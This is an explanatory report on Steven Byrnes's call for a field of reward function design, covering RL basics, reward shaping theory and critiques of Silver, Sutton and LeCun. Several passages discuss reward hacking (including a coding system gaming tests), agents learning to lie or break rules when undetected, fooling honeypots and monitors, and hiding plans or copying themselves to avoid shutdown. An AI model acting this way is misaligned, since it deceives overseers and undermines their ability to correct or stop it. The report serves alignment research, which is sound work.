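# Does reward function design deserve its own field of alignment research?

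## What is a reward function, and what is being proposed?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high numbers become more frequent. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. It may be a few lines of code or a second trained model, and it determines what counts as success during training. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Steven Byrnes argued that almost nobody studies which reward function would make a very capable AI system care about people, and he called for a field of AI alignment research devoted to the question. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

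### The loop, the return and the forecast

Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL) divide the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, then receives a reward and a new state from the environment. A common teaching example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. Its reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. These rewards don't specify where to look or when to recharge, so the robot has to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The goal is a policy that earns a high total reward in the long run.

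The usual measure of "the long run" is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward matters, and close to 1 distant rewards count almost in full. The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best even when the reward function stays the same. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Brad Knox gives the example of an agent choosing between two loops. One gives a reward of 1 and then nothing, and the other gives nothing and then 2. The first loop is better if γ is below one half, and the second if γ is above it. At realistic settings, discounting shrinks later rewards more than one might guess. Knox calculates that for a driving program that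 makes ten decisions a second with γ at 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away carries a tenth of its full weight.

The reward function scores what happens. The value function is the agent's own learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring from now on. In a textbook example, an agent moves at random around a grid of 25 squares and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move out of square A earns 10 points and puts the agent in the bottom row, where it is likely to bump into the edge. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that landing square has a value of −1.3, so square A has a value of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8. This is lower than the reward of 10 because the value includes what comes afterwards.

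This matters for planning. An agent that compares several plans has to rely on its value function, since the reward for a plan arrives only after the agent has carried it out. In a companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes illustrates the gap with addictive drugs. Taking the drug would trigger a strong reward in the brain, yet many people refuse it, because their learned forecast of where it leads is bad. The forecast wins. (The example treats the human brain as a kind of RL system, a view that Byrnes himself calls controversial.)

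### A few characters of code

The effect of the reward function is easiest to see in board games. Byrnes uses the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. If such a program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training makes it better at winning. If the two signs are swapped and the rest of the code stays the same, training makes it better at losing. In Reversi, where the player with more discs at the end wins, the altered program would become a superhuman player of what Byrnes calls "Anti-Reversi", a different game with its own strategy. This is a thought experiment, but there is little to dispute in it, because only the sign of the reward distinguishes a win from a loss in training.

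Reward functions are also unusually easy to design for board games, because the rules determine who won and a short program can check the result. Driving is harder. Knox imagines a reward of +1 for each stretch of road covered and −1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes totals +3, while a car that never leaves its parking space totals 0. The reward function therefore ranks the crash above staying parked, the opposite of what any reasonable passenger would prefer. Knox and his co-workers found the same inversion in seven of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that they could analyse in this way.

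Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, as the person with a stake in them would. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These scores put the three outcomes in the right order, but a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If the person would refuse those odds, the reward function is not perfectly aligned and needs different numbers.

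### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when an agent scores well on its reward function in a way the designer did not want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an RL agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

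The agent found a very good policy for the reward it had. The error was in treating points as a measure of racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that helps an agent learn a task faster, and says it changed the best strategy from finishing to circling. This description fits the points' effect better than their origin, since OpenAI says they were the game's own scoring system.

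The problem also occurs outside video games. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, cites an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. The system wrote "let's hack" and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

An agent can also go wrong when its reward function has no fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained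 on an acceptable reward keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward during training, so the agent could not learn to tell them apart from the reward alone.

A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gave the same result. In the original experiment, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. They had made the levels more varied and left the reward unchanged, so at least some failures of this kind can be remedied without redesigning the reward.

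### Where language models differ

The AI systems that most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained with RL only late in their development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, which learns to predict what comes next and in the process picks up facts, styles and habits of reasoning. Post-training then refines the network, partly through further imitation, using examples the developers have selected, and partly through RL.

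The reward used to train a language model with RL can come from judgements or from automatic checks. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. AI judges can make the comparisons instead, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists among the method's recent extensions. In RL from verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer is correct or whether the code passes its tests. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length from simple rules that rewarded correct answers in the correct format. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), verifiable rewards are now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents.

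AlphaZero, by contrast, had no human games to imitate and learned its choices from reward. In this report, "RL agent" means a system that, like AlphaZero, learns its choices mainly from reward, often with planning, even if it also learns from human text. A language model with a great deal of added RL training is somewhere between imitating humans and being an RL agent, and people disagree about how close it is to the latter. Knox even says that the "reward function" in RL from human feedback is not a reward function in the usual sense.

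This report compares reward function design with two established areas of alignment research, interpretability and scalable oversight. Interpretability researchers study what a neural network represents and computes internally, whereas ordinary testing examines only its behavior. Their methods can sometimes suggest whether a model internally treats a statement as true, which, as the *Singapore Consensus 2026* explains, helps distinguish dishonesty from error. Scalable oversight is research on how to judge AI work that people cannot easily check themselves, such as a very long program. In one approach, a second AI system looks for mistakes and points them out, so that a human judge has to assess only the criticism.

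### The proposal

Byrnes, a physicist by training, is an alignment researcher and a research fellow at Astera, a non-profit. The field he proposes would look for reward functions that would make an RL agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) care about people's welfare for its own sake. By AGI he means AI that can invent technologies or found and run a company. The work would draw partly on AI research and partly on neuroscience, because the brain's innate rewards produce compassion in people, at least sometimes. Its product would be a reward function that someone could run, not just a description in English of good motives. Byrnes counts existing techniques as part of the field, including reward shaping, rewards for curiosity and methods that infer a reward from human behaviour, but he thinks most of what it needs has yet to be invented. He presents the work as contingency planning,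 in case AGI turns out to be an RL agent. He adds that if no suitable reward function exists, that would be worth knowing too.

By "care", Byrnes is referring to an AI's motives. An agent that behaves well because good behaviour has been rewarded so far would not satisfy him. Definitions of alignment often mention an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But the *Singapore Consensus 2026* observes that current alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists still know little about what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

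People who say reward function design deserves its own field are making several claims. They are saying that the problem is important, because much would go wrong if nobody solved it, that it is neglected, because it receives little effort relative to its size, and that it is tractable, because additional effort would solve much of it. People who compare causes commonly weigh these three together. Calling for a separate field also implies that the same people would get further with their own meetings, funding and training than they would inside existing groups.

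Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If no reward function could make a very capable agent safe, the problem might be serious and neglected, yet little work on it would be useful beyond establishing that fact. If advanced AI develops from language models whose character comes mostly from pretraining, the few people now working on rewards for RL agents could be about the right number. And even if reward design proves to be important, neglected and tractable, a separate field might be a poor way to reach the engineers who train these systems and would have to use the results.

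## Why would reward design need a field of its own?

Byrnes based *We need a field of Reward Function Design* on a five-minute talk and left some of its steps implicit. In full, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone may build AGI as an RL agent.
2. The reward function is a tiny part of such an agent's code, but it largely determines what the agent pursues.
3. The reward functions that come readily to mind would produce an agent that does not care whether people live or die.
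4. Nobody knows of a reward function that would do better.
5. The people trying to build such agents are not seriously looking for one.

He concludes that alignment researchers should start looking now, because he expects events to move too fast for anyone to begin later. The argument depends on all five premises. If an obvious reward function would work, there would be little to research, and if the builders already had good people working on the problem, a new field would duplicate their work.

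### Earlier versions of the argument

Most of this is old, as Byrnes acknowledges in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025). He writes that alignment researchers understood nearly all of it fifteen years earlier, and he cites Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). That paper argues that an RL agent's goal is to maximise its reward, a goal people don't share, so a very capable agent would often work against them. In 2014 Dewey proposed the “reward engineering principle”, which holds that as RL systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult.

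Murray Shanahan wrote in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) that everything depends in the end on the AI's reward function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, presented reward hacking to machine-learning researchers as one of five practical problems to work on. It gave the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, which might just close its eyes.

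Byrnes also thinks that nearly all existing reward functions share one flaw, and he suggests looking to the human brain for an alternative.

### RL agents as a route to AGI

Serious researchers are trying to do this. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Its first funding round reportedly raised about $1 billion, a record for a European startup, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a profile of Silver. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, has Oak Lab, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has AMI Labs.

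Silver and Sutton (2025) give a technical reason for the bet in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know, and that the supply of human data that would improve a strong system is running out. An agent that learns from its own actions makes new data as it goes. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

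Another of Byrnes's reasons is that the human brain is the only known general intelligence, and he considers it an RL agent. He says a person learns to drive in about 30 hours with little instruction, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

Readers of the essay objected to this comparison. A learner driver already has years of experience moving about in the world, on top of whatever evolution supplied. Engineers and lawmakers have also spent a century fitting roads, signs and rules to human abilities, after early motorists drove in ways that would now make a driverless-car team redesign its system. A blind person cannot learn to drive safely in a week, and an immigrant who speaks neither English nor Welsh cannot pass the British theory test, but the person's innate rewards are not the cause in either case. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems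 learn and reason* (2022), LeCun, who shares Byrnes's interest in agents of this kind, uses nearly the same example, with 20 hours of practice. He credits "world models" rather than rewards, meaning the internal models that let a new driver foresee a skid on snow without having had one.

Byrnes replied that he had never credited human abilities to the human reward function. He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough to produce an agent far more capable than people, though a misaligned one. This is consistent with his essay, where the driving example supports premise 1 and the reward function matters only for what the agent does with its abilities. Still, if prior experience explains the 30 hours, the comparison is poor evidence that RL is what language models lack, since they too start with an enormous amount of prior experience. Byrnes's list of what language models cannot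 do also dates from December 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. But premise 1 is only that someone may build AGI this way, and the money and people involved are enough to support that. Whether the question still matters if language models get there first is a separate issue.

### What a reward function can detect

RL researchers outside alignment agree that the reward function is very influential. *Designing Rewards For Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) calls it "arguably the most important knob designers have", but also notes that many different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour.

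In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes himself distinguishes the reward function from the agent's motives, because training comes between the two and can distort the result. The word "largely" in premise 2 is therefore necessary.

The problem is hard because a reward function has to be code that runs. In an earlier essay, *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes considers how to give a songbird an inborn wish to sing well. "I want to sing well" is a complicated thought that most birds probably cannot have, and a genome has no practical way to find it in a bird's brain and mark it as desirable. A designer in this position has to reward something else that a simple mechanism can detect.

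### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes's main example applies this to honesty. In practice, a negative reward for lying is the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one. They are the same because a reward function can penalise only the lies it detects.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a successful lie and loses 10 for a detected one. If the chance of detection is p, the expected reward from lying is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10, or 1 − 11p, which is positive whenever p is below about 9 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to about 1 percent. The agent would then learn to lie less often, but it would still gain by lying when it is confident enough that it won't be caught, and it would gain more than before from being good at concealment.

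In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that training would teach an agent to break rules when nobody will notice. An agent learns not to break a rule by sometimes breaking it and losing reward, but some violations will go undetected, and the reward function will reinforce those. "Follow the rule unless nobody will notice" therefore predicts reward better than "follow the rule". Byrnes doubts that the agent would settle on the second rule just because it is simpler, since RL systems already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions increase reward. For example, MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

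Developers could also set traps, known as honeypots, and penalise an agent that falls for one. Byrnes expects the agent to conclude only that this particular opportunity was a trap. He compares it to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several escape attempts, but who will still leave if a riot opens the gates and a bus is waiting outside. With this analogy, Byrnes assumes part of what he should prove, because the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, while an agent acquires its motives from the same training that contains the traps. For his argument to work, the agent must get its motive from violations that go undetected, and the strength of that motive will depend on how many there are.

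Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because RL does not reliably find the best available strategy and an agent might never find this one. After a reader's criticism, he also put less weight on the claim that small evasions lead gradually to large deceptions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has placed most hope in reward functions that get smarter as the agent does. Byrnes concedes that capable AI monitors might keep the evasions from growing very serious, but he says that the monitors would still miss something and the agent would still learn that what they miss is worth doing.

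Byrnes generalizes from the example by calling a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour rather than thoughts and feelings. Points in a video game are a behaviorist reward, and so is the output of a reward model that reads a chatbot's answer. Non-behaviorist rewards also depend on the agent's internal state. A familiar example is a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for encountering something new to it. The agent might get this reward the first time it visits a room but not the tenth, because by then it is familiar with the room.

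A reward function that penalised lying itself would need evidence about what the agent believes, so that it could compare the belief with the statement. Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this, and he illustrates it in *Reward Function Design* with a spider. Evolution could build a detector for a big spider in view, but not a direct detector for the belief that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider triggered negative reward, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. They don't, so some signal must carry over from seeing the spider to thinking about it and feed into the reward.

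The distinction between behaviorist and non-behaviorist rewards helps identify a flaw but doesn't show how to fix it. Byrnes says that curiosity rewards make alignment harder, and he accepts that his pessimistic argument also applies to at least some non-behaviorist rewards. If an agent loses reward when a detector catches it having a dishonest thought, it has a reason to think in ways the detector misses.

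### Correcting the agent along the way

RL researchers already deal with bad reward functions by training an agent, seeing what it does, and changing the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. When the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon, for instance, its designers could have added rewards for waypoints along the course. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working, and making money, for a good while.

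He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough in the real world to anticipate what their programmers will do. A person who suspects the cafeteria will be closed packs a lunch. With the same foresight, an agent whose plans depend on not being switched off would hide those plans or copy itself somewhere its programmers can't reach.

Byrnes accepts that earlier, clumsier agents would attempt this and fail, which would warn everyone, but he doubts the warning would lead to a solution. Programmers have seen agents game their rewards for decades, and they have patched each case without finding a general fix. One reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to get very capable systems, in which case commercial pressure would lead them to solve it. Byrnes answered that companies will certainly train away flagrant lying, because they can see it, but that he worries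 about what they can't see. Present evidence can't easily settle this disagreement, since both sides expect visible failures to get fixed.

### Three kinds of proposal that fail

In July 2026 Byrnes sorted the reward functions that people most often suggest to him into three categories.

Some proposed reward functions would be horrifying if an agent ruthlessly maximised them. Rewarding an agent each time a supervisor presses an "approve" button sounds harmless only if one imagines the agent earning the reward by being helpful, because it could also get the button pressed by kidnapping the supervisor's children. Other proposals, such as a reward function that is "all about cooperation" or "all about flourishing", are too vague to criticise until somebody writes the code.

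In the remaining category, a trained model makes the judgement. Byrnes's argument here relies on a well-known weakness of such models, which can give high scores to inputs unlike those they were trained on. When Google researchers searched in 2015 for the images that an image classifier scored most highly, they got bizarre patterns, because the search had moved away from the kind of picture the classifier was trained on. Byrnes expects a strong agent to exploit any learned judge in the same way. A resourceful person paid for years to get high scores from a language model would become an expert in tricking it. A designer could penalise the agent for straying from familiar situations, but this would also block the new ideas that are the reason for building such an agent.

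This list covers popular reward functions that fail, but it does not show that every possible one does. Byrnes thinks a good one probably exists, with human compassion as his main evidence. His examples also give the agent great power from the start. A critic can reply that a young agent could not force anyone to press a button, and that any clumsy attempt would reduce its reward while its motives were still forming. It might then come to value approval that people give freely. Byrnes thinks the undetected cases would prevent this too, so premise 3 depends largely on the argument about lying.

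### Silver and Sutton's user-guided reward

Silver and Sutton object to how language models get their rewards today. A human expert usually judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, so the system can never find a strategy better than the expert can recognise. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, a person can report whether a cake tasted good, and a health assistant can base its reward on resting heart rate and hours of sleep.

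Silver and Sutton propose keeping such an agent useful to people by letting the user steer its reward. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The agent learns to pursue the current combination of signals, while a higher level of learning adjusts that combination using feedback about the user's satisfaction. If the reward is wrong, people's concern will show up in the feedback and the system can correct it. For example, it could correct a paperclip-making agent's reward before the agent consumed the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them, but say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They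 also accept that long-running autonomous agents leave people fewer chances to intervene.

Byrnes replies by describing how each signal could go wrong. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and steps could force the user to exercise without end, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. He thinks the upper level does not help. If there are a hundred signals and every possible weighting of them is dangerous, a clever method for choosing a weighting only moves the agent around "a 100-dimensional snake pit". And if the upper level rewards user satisfaction, the agent can gain by manipulating the user's feedback.

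The snake-pit argument depends on the claim that every weighting is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples but does not prove. The deeper disagreement is over correction. Silver and Sutton rely on people noticing a bad reward and the system adjusting in time, which builds the debugging loop into the agent. Their proposal needs an explanation of why a very capable agent would not interfere with that process, but they do not give one.

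In a DeepMind podcast, Silver said that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Sutton answered Byrnes on X within a day or so of the essay, and the two exchanged posts. Byrnes credits Sutton with inspiring two objections that he has since tried to answer. The first is that choosing an AGI's reward function infringes its autonomy. Byrnes responds that there is no neutral default, because a programmer starts from an empty file and has to write something. The second is that AGIs will be kind to us if we are kind to them. He thinks an agent will lastingly reciprocate kindness only if it is already somewhat disposed to value people, and he cites European colonists' mistreatment of the Native Americans who had helped them. These answers defend the importance of the question, but they do not address Sutton's broader complaint, made in a talk,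 that people are treating something that does not yet exist as a threat.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. One module computes the agent's "discomfort". As Meta AI describes it, part of this module is a trainable critic that predicts future discomfort, much like a value function. The other part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and LeCun wants it to stay that way so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift. It would include something like pain, hunger when a robot's battery is low, and curiosity, as well as social drives that make the agent seek human company, enjoy praise and find people's pain unpleasant.

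In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023), Byrnes quotes these passages and argues that several of the drives would set the agent against its owners. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from the charger.

LeCun does not explain how to compute the social drives, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and a frozen copy of it would become part of the intrinsic cost. A roomful of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for keeping the drug flowing, might then get a near-perfect score. The robot might also discover that films with certain odd textures score even higher than people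 do.

One reader pointed out that LeCun's module would take its input from the agent's internal picture of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the scores more robust in new situations, but people would then have to rate internal states they cannot read. On this reading, the design is also hard to class as purely behaviorist, which counts a little in its favour by Byrnes's standard. The layered world model in LeCun's design is called H-JEPA, and a longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to meet the criticisms.

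LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. In August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, he repeated that AI systems should have built-in guardrails that work like animal instincts, including empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. A programmer could at least begin to write the rule against running people over, but empathy is a motive, and LeCun has yet to explain what code would produce it.

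Silver, Sutton and LeCun have all thought about the reward function, so premise 5 is too strong if it means that none of the builders thinks about it. Byrnes concedes this when he calls their proposals good "by the standards of this field". But their published discussions of it are short. Silver and Sutton spend a little over one of their paper's eight pages on rewards, and most of that discussion is about capability.

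### Textbooks and neuroscience

Byrnes also claims that a 300-page RL textbook will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, with the rest on maximising it. The standard textbook is Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The second edition (2018) is about 500 pages long and has a few pages on "Designing Reward Signals" (section 17.4, in the last chapter), plus a shorter passage on goals and rewards near the beginning. "A few paragraphs" is therefore an exaggeration, but only around one percent of the book is about reward design.

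A short guide to reward design from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2024) lists the section as its first reference. Its advice gives a fair idea of what practitioners worry about. The guide recommends adding intermediate rewards, since an agent learns little if it is rewarded only for winning, and keeping rewards similar in size to keep learning stable. It also warns that complicated rewards can create loopholes, but none of this advice concerns an agent that might deceive its designer.

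Universities have begun to spend more time teaching reward design. In Harvard's *Designing Reward Functions*, a lecture from an introductory RL course, students devise a reward for a ride-sharing service. When they studied the standard mathematical model of RL, the reward function was, in the slides' words, "pre-defined". Knox has devoted a whole lecture to how reward functions go wrong, with separate parts on shaping, discounting and design by trial and error. Byrnes's claim that reward design is neglected is therefore wrong in general, but it is much more plausible for the narrower problem of making a very capable agent care about people, which these lectures were not designed to address.

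Byrnes's parallel claim about neuroscience is harder to check. He says the brain's reward function lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while researchers who connect neuroscience with AI study how the cortex and other areas learn from it. He gives no count, but LeCun's paper fits the pattern. It compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a different structure, and goes no further into how an animal's drives are wired. Byrnes limits his claim to the researchers interested in AI, and it would not hold for neuroscience as a whole, because physiologists have long studied the hypothalamus for its part in hunger, thirst and body temperature. Some of the expertise the proposed field would need may therefore already exist among people who study appetite and have no particular interest in AI.

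## What has reward-shaping research solved, and what does it leave out?

The actuaries' advice to add intermediate rewards describes reward shaping, which RL researchers have studied since the 1990s. Shaping has the firmest mathematics of any work on reward design. Some of this research helps agents learn faster, and some helps a reward function match a stated task. Byrnes's question is about an agent's motives, and even an excellent result on learning speed or fidelity to a task may not address it.

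### A bonus that backfires

In a simple example, an agent moves between two places, A and B, and a goal, G. From A it can only go to B. From B it can return to A or go on to G, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the task. No other move gives a reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going from A through B to G is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and circling between A and B forever is worth 0, so the best policy is to head for G.

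Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move from A to B, because that move is progress. Going to G is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. But an agent that keeps returning to A collects the bonus on every second move, which is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Under the new reward, the best policy is to move back and forth between A and B and never reach G.

A smaller bonus would have done no harm, since heading for G gives the higher return as long as the bonus is below about 0.84. That limit falls to about 0.08 when γ is 0.99. A designer can calculate the limit for three states, but in a realistic task this would require knowing a good deal about the best policy in advance, even though the agent is being trained to find that policy.

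In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, not around the goal as some later accounts say. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

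### Why the right bonuses cancel

A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its "potential", which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

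The agent trains on the task reward plus F. By the theorem, a policy is optimal for this sum if and only if it is optimal for the task reward alone.

To see why, follow the bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the agent's starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

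In the example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and moving back gives −1, so each circle nets 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Moving from B to G gives 4 − 1 = 3, so going from A to G is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, the same as without a bonus. If the agent starts at B instead, heading for G is worth 3 rather than 4, and circling is worth −1 rather than 0. Both values drop by Φ(B), so the choice between them stays the same. The bicycle problem can be fixed in the same way, by making the penalty for riding away from the goal equal to the reward for riding towards it, apart from a small correction for discounting.

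*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys the area and lists the theorem's conditions. The potential must be bounded and stay fixed during training, and γ must be below 1. In a task that ends, the final state normally needs a potential of zero, because otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over. If G had a potential of −5, for example, going there would be worth −0.45, and the agent would do better to keep circling, which is worth 0. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training, as long as each bonus uses the first state's potential when the agent leaves it and the next state's potential when the agent reaches it.

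Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves therefore has no other safe bonus. A designer who knows more may have other options, and Bahrpeyma describes several wider families of bonuses that preserve the optimal policy under extra assumptions.

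### A head start for the value function

The benefit of shaping is faster learning. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the true worth of each state to an agent that acts as well as possible. In the example, B is worth 4 and A is worth 3.6. With those numbers as potentials, each move on the way to the goal earns a total of 0, while the wrong turn from B back to A earns 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76, so the agent can tell good moves from bad ones by looking one step ahead.

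*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several standard learning algorithms, an agent that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. This kind of shaping in effect gives the agent a better first guess, which training then corrects using the task reward.

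How much time a good first guess saves depends on the task. Ng, Harada and Russell reported substantial savings in small grid worlds. For a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only a marginal gain in speed over ordinary shaping, although results depended much less on the size of the bonuses when they were potential-based.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the task reward, even when that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, the game's points made circling the lagoon a better policy than finishing the race, and no potential-based bonus could have changed that. A well-chosen bonus might have helped the agent learn to circle the lagoon sooner. The same limit applies to Byrnes's example of lying. If the task reward penalises only the lies it detects, and telling a lie with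 a 2 percent chance of detection is better rewarded on average than honesty, that remains true after shaping.

The theorem also does not distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. While the coin in CoinRun was always at the right-hand end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" were both optimal, and would have remained so under any potential. The theorem is a complete answer to the question of how to help an agent learn a task without changing the task. A smaller group of researchers has taken up the separate question of where the task reward should come from.

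### Searching for a reward function

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines an optimal reward function by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but an animal learns from hunger, thirst, pain and curiosity, which are only indirectly related to reproduction. In the paper's definition, a fitness function scores the agent's whole life, and the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.

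They tested the idea by exhaustive search. In one experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from life to life. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, over lives of 75,000 steps. Many did better than the best reward function based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. The size of this difference mattered a great deal, because agents that were rewarded too much for not being thirsty drank often and ate too little.

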